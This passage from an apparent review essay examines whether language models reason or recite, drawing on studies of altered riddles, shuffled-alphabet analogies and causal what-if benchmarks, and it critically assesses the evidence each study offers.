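Here the right answers look suspicious. A model may have memorized them, since the puzzles appeared with published solutions between 2010 and 2025. It may also know some Pali, a real language with a large literature, or infer a missing word from others that share its stem. Majmudar and Filatova treat anything between two spaces as a single unit, so they count a word as lost even if its parts appear elsewhere, and they don't claim to have ruled out such inferences. Still, a model that uses its knowledge of Pali to answer correctly hasn't followed the instruction to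 rely on the examples.

### Lions that haven't eaten for three days

In an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, one full of armed killers, and one full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, changed three years to three days. They report that GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions, on the grounds that lions can't survive three days without food.

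The models repeated an explanation that depends on how long the lions have gone without food, even though that length of time had changed. This is better evidence of recitation than a wrong answer alone. One could reasonably reject the official answer, that the first room is safest because its fire is in a fireplace, since the puzzle describes the room as "full of fireplace of raging fires". But lions do survive for three days without food, and a model that had worked out its answer from the new number would have had no reason to say they don't.

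The benchmark contains 25 familiar puzzles and 149 such variants. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the familiar puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 solved 60%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute some of the gains to reasoning. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed. But these are two different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much smaller. The newer model solved 37 variants that the older one failed, and failed 25 that the older one solved. A prompt telling the model to reread the question and not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions improved the commercial models by about 10% and the open ones by 5 to 10 points.

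Some other variants are also hard to mark. In one familiar problem, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each walks in a random direction. The probability that at least two collide is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which happens in two of the eight possible cases. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is zero. Several models answered 3/4, and one wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That seems forgivable, since one can't pick a particular direction at random, so a reader has to disregard either "randomly" or "clockwise".

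Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but they don't give scores for people solving them. Their "human" accuracy is the accuracy of the *models* as judged by three people, which they compare with the accuracy according to an automatic marker. People might well find the lions easy, especially if they had never heard the riddle. Those who knew it might make the same mistake as the models. To find out, one would have to ask both groups to solve it and explain their answers.

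### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

Puzzles like these are famous, and many of the variants are deliberately tricky. An earlier test, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), used plain school arithmetic. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and filled in the names and numbers in each one in 50 different ways. Scores varied across the 50 versions, and most models did worse than on the original questions.

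Desi Ivanova and colleagues later objected that many of these differences were no larger than one would expect from chance. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of solving each question. On a set of 100 questions, its score will have a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. One set may then give 76% and another 84% without any change in the model's ability. The difference between the best and worst of 50 such sets will be larger still. The critics also argued that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder for reasons that have nothing to do with memory.

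Mirzadeh and colleagues' other test is harder to explain this way. They added to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count, but some models subtracted the five. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%, depending on the model, which is far more than chance could have.

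On Dellsén's account, someone who understands the problem knows that the number of kiwis doesn't depend on their size. But nearly every clause in a school problem matters, so a reader may reasonably expect this one to matter too. A pupil who subtracted five might understand counting well but have guessed wrongly what the teacher wanted. As with the two cars, it would help to know how the model answers after being told that some details are irrelevant.

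### Premises that contradict what everyone knows

The puzzles so far have changed conditions that the answer depends on. Logic problems allow a change that shouldn't affect the answer, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether they are true. The earlier argument about corgis, reptiles and plants is as valid as an argument of the same form about mammals. A solver with a general procedure for logic should ignore the fact that its premises are false.

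Wu and colleagues tested this with FOLIO, a set of logic problems written in ordinary English. Most of its premises agree with common sense, and the researchers rewrote them by hand to conflict with it. The task was still to determine whether a conclusion followed from the premises. To check comprehension, the researchers gave the models an original premise and its rewritten version and asked which one was true in the problem. GPT-4 did worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals, as it did on the other changed tasks.

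People are also bad at ignoring what they know. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. People accepted about 71% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and about 10% when it wasn't. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the same reasoning would imply that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too.

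Another well-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. But when the same logical problem is about people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young.

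In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on simple inferences, arguments like the one about the roses, and the selection task. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logical answer. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and they did better on the selection task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

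This makes it harder to infer a lack of understanding from a drop in accuracy. If a drop under false premises showed that models don't understand logic, the same evidence would show that most people don't either. Some readers will accept that conclusion. A more modest one is that people and models can have some general ability to reason and still be influenced by what they have already learned. They may, however, make the same mistake for different reasons.

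How much the solver has to keep track of may also matter. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests language models on sentences with nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and the hardest sentences have six. Half of the 360 sentences are plausible. The other half pair nouns with verbs that don't suit them, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A reader must use the grammar to tell who seated the waiter, because knowing about waiters and mailmen gives the wrong answer.

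Models that answered without reasoning did about equally well on both kinds of sentence when there were one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the gap averaged more than 9 points. As the grammar became harder to follow, the models seem to have relied more on what usually happens. With the altered football database, the gap also grew as the questions needed more steps.

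Knowledge of the world didn't always help. On questions about the result of someone's action, the models did worse with plausible sentences, perhaps because they could guess a likely result instead of reading the one in the sentence. The plausible sentences also use verbs such as "hit" and "saw", while the others use rarer ones such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", so unfamiliar wording may explain part of the gap.

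Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 people. Plausibility helped them at some levels of nesting and hurt them at others, so the results lacked the steady pattern found in the models. But only three people read each of eight sentences, which is too little evidence to say that people and models differ.

### A new order of operations

By convention, 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, because multiplication comes before addition. If addition came first, it would be 20. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used changes like this to test two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They had trained both by reinforcement learning, rewarding each model when its final answer to a maths problem was right. Developers train many reasoning models in the same general way.

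An ordinary test had shown no sign of memorised answers. The larger model scored 74% on a set of test problems whether it had practised on separate training problems or on the test problems themselves.

Chen and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite some of the problems, replacing a true mathematical rule with a false one. An answer counted as right only if the model applied the new rule. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both lost about 45% of their original scores. In an example with a new order of operations, the model still used the ordinary order.

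A false rule can affect more of a problem than its author intended. If addition comes before multiplication, 3x + 5 no longer means what it does in a textbook, and a solver has to decide whether to rewrite every formula it remembers. Three PhD students checked 50 of the rewritten problems for such faults and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If those shares hold for the whole set, faulty problems can explain only a small part of a 34-point drop.

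Chen and colleagues call the result "definitive evidence" that the model matches patterns and doesn't reason flexibly. This goes too far, since the larger model still applied the false rule correctly in 41% of the problems. The paper also gives scores on the rewritten problems only for models trained with reinforcement learning, so the training may have made the models more rigid, less rigid, or neither.

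### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

All the models tested on RoR-Bench and *PHANTOM RECALL* date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A high score by a current model on the same problems would be somewhat hard to interpret, because RoR-Bench has been on the web since April 2025. A newer model's training data may include the changed problems and their answers, such as that the cars never meet.

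New questions avoid this for a while. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 of them, some with pictures, on skills such as counting objects, following instructions and doing simple sums. They come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

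The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The lower figure therefore doesn't by itself show that the variations confused the models, though it does show how unreliable a 97% success rate can be. We wouldn't expect someone who understood how to count the mugs on a table to miscount one table in thirty, though they might if they were tired.

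Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a wrong answer looked absurd to a human reader. The scores show that the best models had learned to answer nearly all the questions selected this way, but they don't estimate how often those models fail on easy questions in general.

The exam provides only limited evidence about changed premises. Two of its 136 families test causal and counterfactual reasoning, and eight test whether a model can follow rules for manipulating symbols regardless of their meaning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, so many of the remaining failures may come from misperceiving the pictures.

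## Why do researchers disagree about analogies in a reshuffled alphabet?

If a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer i j k e follows another rule that fits the example, "replace the last letter with e". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study how people see that two situations are alike, using puzzles that need almost no knowledge of the world.

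In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. They counted the more abstract answer, here i j k m, as correct. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student on most types of problem, and they concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. They acknowledged that some web pages discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3's training data may have included similar ones.

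### Two letters after r

To make that less likely to help, Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, put the alphabet in a random order, shown here in groups of five:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

In one of their problems, x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. Only the last letter changes. This alphabet has the sequence k, w, b, so the change from k to b is a move of two places forward. It also has the sequence r, q, a, so r becomes a and the answer is t n j a.

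One can also do it with numbers:

position of the new letter = position of r + (position of b − position of k)

In the new alphabet this is 12 + (6 − 4) = 14, and the fourteenth letter is a. In the ordinary alphabet it is 18 + (2 − 11) = 9, which is i. The order of the alphabet is therefore like the base in an addition problem, in that people hardly ever state it but the right answer depends on it.

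Hodel and West used six types of problem. In three of them, the solver adds the next letter to a string, replaces the last letter with a later one, or replaces the first letter with an earlier one. In the others, the solver deletes a repeated letter, repairs a sequence with one wrong letter, or sorts a jumbled one. With the new alphabet and steps of two letters, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types. It did about as well as before only at deleting repeats and sorting. Both tasks require only letters already in the string, and deleting a repeated letter doesn't require knowing the alphabet.

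When Hodel and West tried these problems on people, 121 students did about as well on them as on the ordinary ones. Webb, who had seen the problems before that test, had expected people to find them much harder too.

But Hodel and West had changed both the order of the alphabet and the size of the steps. Steps of two letters also lowered GPT-3's scores in the ordinary alphabet, on every type of problem except deleting repeats, so the new order can't account for the whole drop. Their evidence that GPT-3 could follow the new alphabet is also fairly weak. They gave it the same kinds of problem with steps of one letter, and were satisfied if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy.

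### Twenty-eight alphabets and some symbols

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made "alphabets" of symbols that aren't letters. They recruited 263 people online, gave each person 14 problems, and excluded four people who failed attention checks. Some problems had extra complications, such as a string to change that had doubled letters (i i j j k k l l) or ran backwards.

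The table gives the percentage of right answers across all the alphabets.

| Extra complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

GPT-3's score of 33.3% slightly overstates its performance because it leaves out the symbol problems with one complication. GPT-3 went out of service before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on them.

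On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. People were less steady on harder problems, and when a problem had one complication, their accuracy also dropped a lot with an alphabet of symbols. So people were more robust than the models mainly on easy puzzles, as Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge.

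They checked whether the models understood the reshuffled alphabet by asking which letter comes just after or just before a given one. For letters that had moved, or whose neighbours had, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time. It often failed to solve analogies in the new alphabet even though it could follow the order of the letters.

They also sorted samples of wrong answers by hand. About 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the example, as the answer i j k e does, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the stated one, which looks like recitation. Almost no one in the human group made that mistake.

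### GPT-4 writes a program

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first paper on the subject, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They argued that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions by counting along a list. Language models are known to be bad at counting, so GPT-4 might be able to reason by analogy and fail only at the counting.

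They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that listed the reshuffled alphabet and looked up the positions of the letters. It found that only the last letter had changed, moving forward two places. It then wrote a second program to move f forward two places, and correctly answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered.

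Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems, far fewer than people did. In the human comparison, 99 people worked on problems with steps of one letter and 97 others on problems with steps of two. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Judging from the error counts, it solved 40 of the 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of the 60 with two-letter steps, or 58% overall.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than code. The version without code got 600 problems and an instruction to give only the answer. The version with code got 120 problems, could write at length before answering, and ran at a setting that makes a model's replies more random. When it refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, the researchers asked again until it answered. With 120 problems, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the test could have missed a real difference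 of several points between GPT-4 and people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu's published version (2025) addresses most of this. When they told GPT-4 with code not to use the code, it solved 22.5% of the problems, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4. Ordinary GPT-4 did somewhat better when allowed to reason step by step, but still clearly worse than people and GPT-4 with code. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the programs themselves.

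GPT-4 might also have seen the answers, since Hodel and West had put their problems online before its training data ended. Webb and colleagues made up another shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did just as well with it.

### Was the counting beside the point?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They reply that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, and doesn't need to work out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They designed their variants to test this understanding. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of these puzzles.

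They are right that a person can solve the puzzles without numbering anything, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4 can. Still, an earlier version of GPT-4 had named the next letter perfectly in their comprehension check, so it could presumably have solved many of the one-step problems if it had recognized that they required only the next letter.

Webb and colleagues' extra evidence can also count against them. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, using distances from −2 to 2, and it was right 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew the possible distances would do better by guessing. They take this to show that counting was the obstacle. But if the rule of a puzzle is "move two places on", then finding the distance between k and b *is* finding the rule. Working out how two things are related is hardly incidental to seeing that another two are related in the same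 way, though adding a long column of figures may be incidental to solving a physics problem.

On problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed that the letters in the example were one apart and never used code to check. The one time it checked, it answered correctly. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence that GPT-4 can't count. One could equally say that it could count accurately with code but didn't notice that the problem required counting.

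The program is nevertheless good evidence against mere recitation, because it takes the stated alphabet as an input and so would work with any other. GPT-4 wrote it without a hint, which suggests that it had registered that the answer depends on the order of letters in the prompt. In the terms used for number bases, it had a general procedure but couldn't carry it out without a program. That is compatible with understanding, since a person who can do long division only on paper still understands it.

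One objection is that the program may have turned a strange problem into a familiar one about numbers, which GPT-4 then solved from memory. Webb and colleagues accept this description but don't think it counts against GPT-4, because people also solve new problems by turning them into ones they know. Psychologists call this re-representation, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) lists it among the processes that make up analogical reasoning. For instance, someone comparing the solar system with an atom might treat the eight planets as a single group.

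This defence is hard to reconcile with the counting explanation. If turning letters into positions is part of reasoning by analogy, then a model that can't do it unaided lacks part of that ability. Webb and colleagues could reply that the ability includes choosing to use positions but not looking them up. That distinction seems reasonable, and GPT-4 did make the choice itself. But their own example conflicts with their claim that GPT-4 used code only to find positions, because the second program also applied the rule and put the answer together.

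They add that GPT-4 made the same kinds of mistake as people. In one sorting problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j. Putting the letters in the order of the reshuffled alphabet gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and gives h a q r j. In the 2024 version of the paper, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule like this one, against 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In the published version, GPT-4's share is 38%.

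The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. Sixteen of the 23 came from sequence-repair problems, which GPT-4 with code failed all 20 times. The figure for people comes from a different set of problems, with many alphabets, so the two shares depend heavily on which problems each group got wrong.

Counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, because the task had no long list to count along. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also tested GPT-3 on grids of numbers, such as 5 5 5 above 6 6 6 above 7 7 and a blank. The blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the usual grids and 77% on the changed ones. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position in all nine places in a simple grid, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy. Perhaps a blank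 at the end let the model just continue the text, which is what it had learned to do.

### Secret codes for eight-year-olds

Hodel and West had warned against reading too much into comparisons with people. Adults would beat children at these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. Hodel and West tested students only to check that their problems were fair. It is more informative to compare how each group's score changes when the alphabet does.

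In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each person and model tried five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with a list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

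| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did far better than the children with the ordinary alphabet but clearly worse than they did with symbols. The children did just as well with the symbols, which were new to them, as with letters they had known for years.

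The conditions weren't quite equal. The models received a solved example that the people didn't, but their answers were limited to ten tokens, which left no room for working. The symbol list printed in the paper ends in "{ ? = :", but three of the paper's five correct answers in the symbol test fit only a list ending in "{ = : )". The people must have seen a list that matched the answers, or the adults couldn't have scored 89%. If the models received the printed list, their scores with symbols are too low. This wouldn't affect the falls in score from the ordinary alphabet to the Greek one.

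Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether each model could name the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one. Most models were worse at two places than at one, which could explain their trouble with two-step puzzles and fits the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 did well on this test in all three alphabets and its analogy scores still fell from 68% to 46%, so difficulty finding a symbol's neighbours doesn't fully explain Claude's drop.

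Puzzles that go backwards were especially hard for the models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports the same for two small open models on Webb, Holyoak and Lu's puzzles. After two solved examples, both models largely solved the puzzles about the next letter but not those about the previous one. On the backward puzzles, the one from Google's Gemma family always got the unchanged third letter right, but got the changed first letter right only 24% of the time. It seems to have identified which letter to leave unchanged without being able to find the replacement for the first. This is the sort of partial failure that Webb and colleagues have in mind.

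People and models also read the puzzles differently. Neither adults nor children ever used a literal rule such as "replace the last letter with c", but the models did so in 5% to 21% of their answers. Stevenson and colleagues accept that such answers could also be correct. Counting them would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, well above the children's 66%. But a literal rule doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet, so a solver can fall back on it when the order is hard to use.

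### What about newer models?

All the models in this dispute are old, and none was a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. The 2026 survey *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still relies on their results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would probably solve most puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, since it could number the letters in its chain of thought or write a program as GPT-4 did. This is a guess based on what GPT-4 could do with code in 2024.

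A correct answer to an analogy puzzle may not reveal which rule a model used. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 puzzles in which a few example grids illustrate a simple idea, such as top versus bottom, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. In one case o3 produced the correct grid, but its rule didn't mention top or bottom and failed on two of the examples. The same may also be true of letter strings, though Webb and colleagues examined GPT-4's explanations and report that its correct answers always came with an accurate one.

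*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested analogies between things that look nothing alike. A solver must apply an idea from a real object or physical process to a pattern in an abstract grid. A range of language models still did distinctly worse than people.

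## How well do models answer what-if questions put to them directly?

A model can add correctly in base 9 and still be unable to identify which sums would have different answers in base 10. Some researchers therefore ask models what-if questions directly.

Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt made a philosophical case for this in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks. Their proposed benchmark, a standard set of test questions, would score the abilities to recall relevant information, arrange it into an explanation, and work out how things would differ in other circumstances. For an unlit lamp, these might be knowing that it has a switch and a bulb, explaining that it is unlit because the bulb broke, and saying whether flipping the switch would help.

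According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher of science De Regt thinks that scientists understand a theory if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculations. By this standard, someone who can say that a shortage of hares will soon mean fewer lynxes would understand something about the equations before solving them. The proposed benchmark measures only performance, so Block's machine with its stored answers could pass it.

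### Numbers that give the answer away

Jin and colleagues released an early test of what-if questions, CLadder, in 2023. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how they built it from causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A program computed the right answer to a question about each graph, and the researchers then translated the questions into English. The roughly 10,000 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels of causal reasoning.

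Early models did slightly better than guessing on CLadder's yes-or-no questions, and current reasoning models often score over 90%. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Suppose 40% of people who don't take a drug recover, compared with 70% of those who do. Whether the drug makes recovery more likely should depend on the causal graph, because healthier people may be more inclined to take it. Yet for two of CLadder's ten types of question, comparing the first two numbers in the question almost always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical method, scored 87% across all ten types after training on superficial features of the questions.

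When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and the background conditions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The graph often made no difference to the right answer, so this small drop doesn't show that the models can't use a graph.

They also deleted either one of the first two probabilities or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher. That expectation seems too strict when one number remains. If you know only that 90% of the people who took a drug recovered, you can reasonably guess that fewer recovered without it. If the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, such guesses would be right three times out of four. You can't guess this way when all the numbers are gone, so scores above 60% do suggest that something else in the questions reveals the answers.

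Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made its answer wrong nearly every time. Clarke and colleagues suspect that models have learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions on the web. They can't check this for models whose training data is secret, but they showed that training on CLadder questions is enough to produce high scores. Four open models that started at 52% to 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 of the questions.

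### Nuv, Druk and Wrox

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, used invented words so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. One question describes a world with these rules and no other causes:

- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog occurs when Druk is absent, and it causes Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which in turn causes Wrox.

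If neither Nuv nor Splee occurred, would Wrox?

Pearl's three steps, abduction, intervention and prediction, work here as they did for the lamp at eight o'clock. Nobody has observed anything in this world, so there are no hidden facts to infer. Setting Nuv and Splee to 0 gives

Druk = Nuv = 0

Plog = 1 − Druk = 1

Skrim = Plog = 1

and so Zimb, Yurd and Wrox are all 1. The answer is yes. In fact Wrox would have occurred with Nuv too, because Druk would then have caused Zimb. Someone who grasped the whole system would see that Wrox doesn't depend on Nuv at all, but the question doesn't ask for that.

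To see what abduction adds, suppose someone observed Blen and asks whether Splee would have occurred without Druk. Only Nuv causes Blen, so Nuv must have occurred. Druk is an effect of Nuv, so if an intervention had removed Druk, Nuv would still have occurred and caused Splee. The answer is again yes. Someone who treated the absence of Druk as evidence would conclude that Nuv was absent too, and wrongly answer no.

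CounterBench has 1,200 questions with five to nine events each, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Some questions change one event, others change several, and some include an observation. Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference took four hours to answer 200 of the questions and averaged 97.75%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the ten models, with three kinds of prompt.

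| Model | Question only | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

CausalCoT, a prompt Jin and colleagues devised for CLadder, has the model extract the graph, classify the question and then reason step by step. CoIn, Chen and colleagues' own prompt, takes the model through Pearl's three steps, with worked examples and a final check.

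Chen and colleagues say that CausalCoT brought little or no improvement for most models, but it raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 22. Most models evidently couldn't answer at once, but several could when they worked through the question. CoIn also supplies the method, so a high score with it shows that a model can follow a procedure, not that it would have found one. One example in the CoIn prompt describes an impossible world, where pexu causes kraz and hwax requires pexu without kraz, yet someone has observed hwax. The prompt still helped, perhaps because the models mainly needed a way to set out their work.

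Results for newer models conflict. *The Illusion of What If* reports CounterBench scores of 77% to 86% for six leading models, including 84% for GPT-5.5. Clarke and colleagues report 49% to 52% for all the leading models they tested. The instructions may explain the difference, as they did for GPT-4o. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports 76% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 and 83% for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, just from asking for step-by-step reasoning. It would be odd if much stronger models could only guess when given the same instructions, so the scores near 50% probably reflect the test conditions more than the models' abilities.

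Avsian and colleagues also found that explaining a few of a model's mistakes to it improves its answers. People explained 4 to 11 mistakes in writing, and another model condensed the explanations into a short note placed before each new question. With the note, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score rose from 69% to 85%.

### Where do the answers go wrong?

Chen and colleagues classified a sample of the errors that models made with CausalCoT. In 86% of them, the model had the causal relationships right but made a mistake in working out what followed.

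In their published answer to the question about Nuv, the model correctly drew an arrow from Druk to Plog, but an arrow doesn't show whether Druk causes or prevents Plog. The model then wrote that without Druk there would be no Plog, and concluded that Wrox wouldn't occur. With CoIn, the model wrote the rule as "NOT" Druk and got the right answer. So some of these errors may come from losing part of a rule before the inference begins.

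Yang and colleagues looked for the weak step more systematically, using 11 sets of questions and seven models. A model had to identify the variables, draw the causal graph, identify the change, and work out its consequences. At each stage, the researchers gave the model the right answers to the earlier stages so that mistakes couldn't carry over. In one of their examples, a student studied for five hours a week without a tutor and scored 78 in an exam. With a tutor, she would have studied for nine hours and scored 85. The hours of study are a mediator, a variable through which the tutor affects the score.

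The models mostly scored above 90 out of 100 on drawing the graph. This is weak evidence of causal insight, because all the graphs follow the same pattern and the models already had the variables. Working out the consequences was harder, even with the graph supplied. GPT-5's scores for the final outcome were 88 on short what-if questions, 83 on arithmetic in other bases and 72 on running programs. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, scored 64, 52 and 41. Both models did better on the mediator than on the outcome, as expected if errors build up along a chain.

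Some of the official answers seem too narrow. For a marathon runner who collapses, the expected mediator is dehydration. Yang and colleagues attribute the answer "overexertion" to overthinking, but it is also a good explanation for the collapse.

### What if smartphones had never caught on?

WhatIfBench, the test in *The Illusion of What If*, requires models to explain why an outcome would change, which a yes-or-no question doesn't test. Its 220 questions come from public sources such as *xkcd*'s *What If* and forums about alternative history. Just over half are about science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society.

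The question of what the world would be like without smartphones has no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, scores each explanation in two ways. It breaks the explanation into claims and causal links, and calculates the share of links that the text clearly supports. It also scores the explanation against criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

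GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and the other four leading models scored between 52 and 56. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a causal gap, which is a missing or unsupported step. GPT-5.5 had such gaps in 49% of its weak answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 70%. Drifting from the premise was less common, at 15% for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the others.

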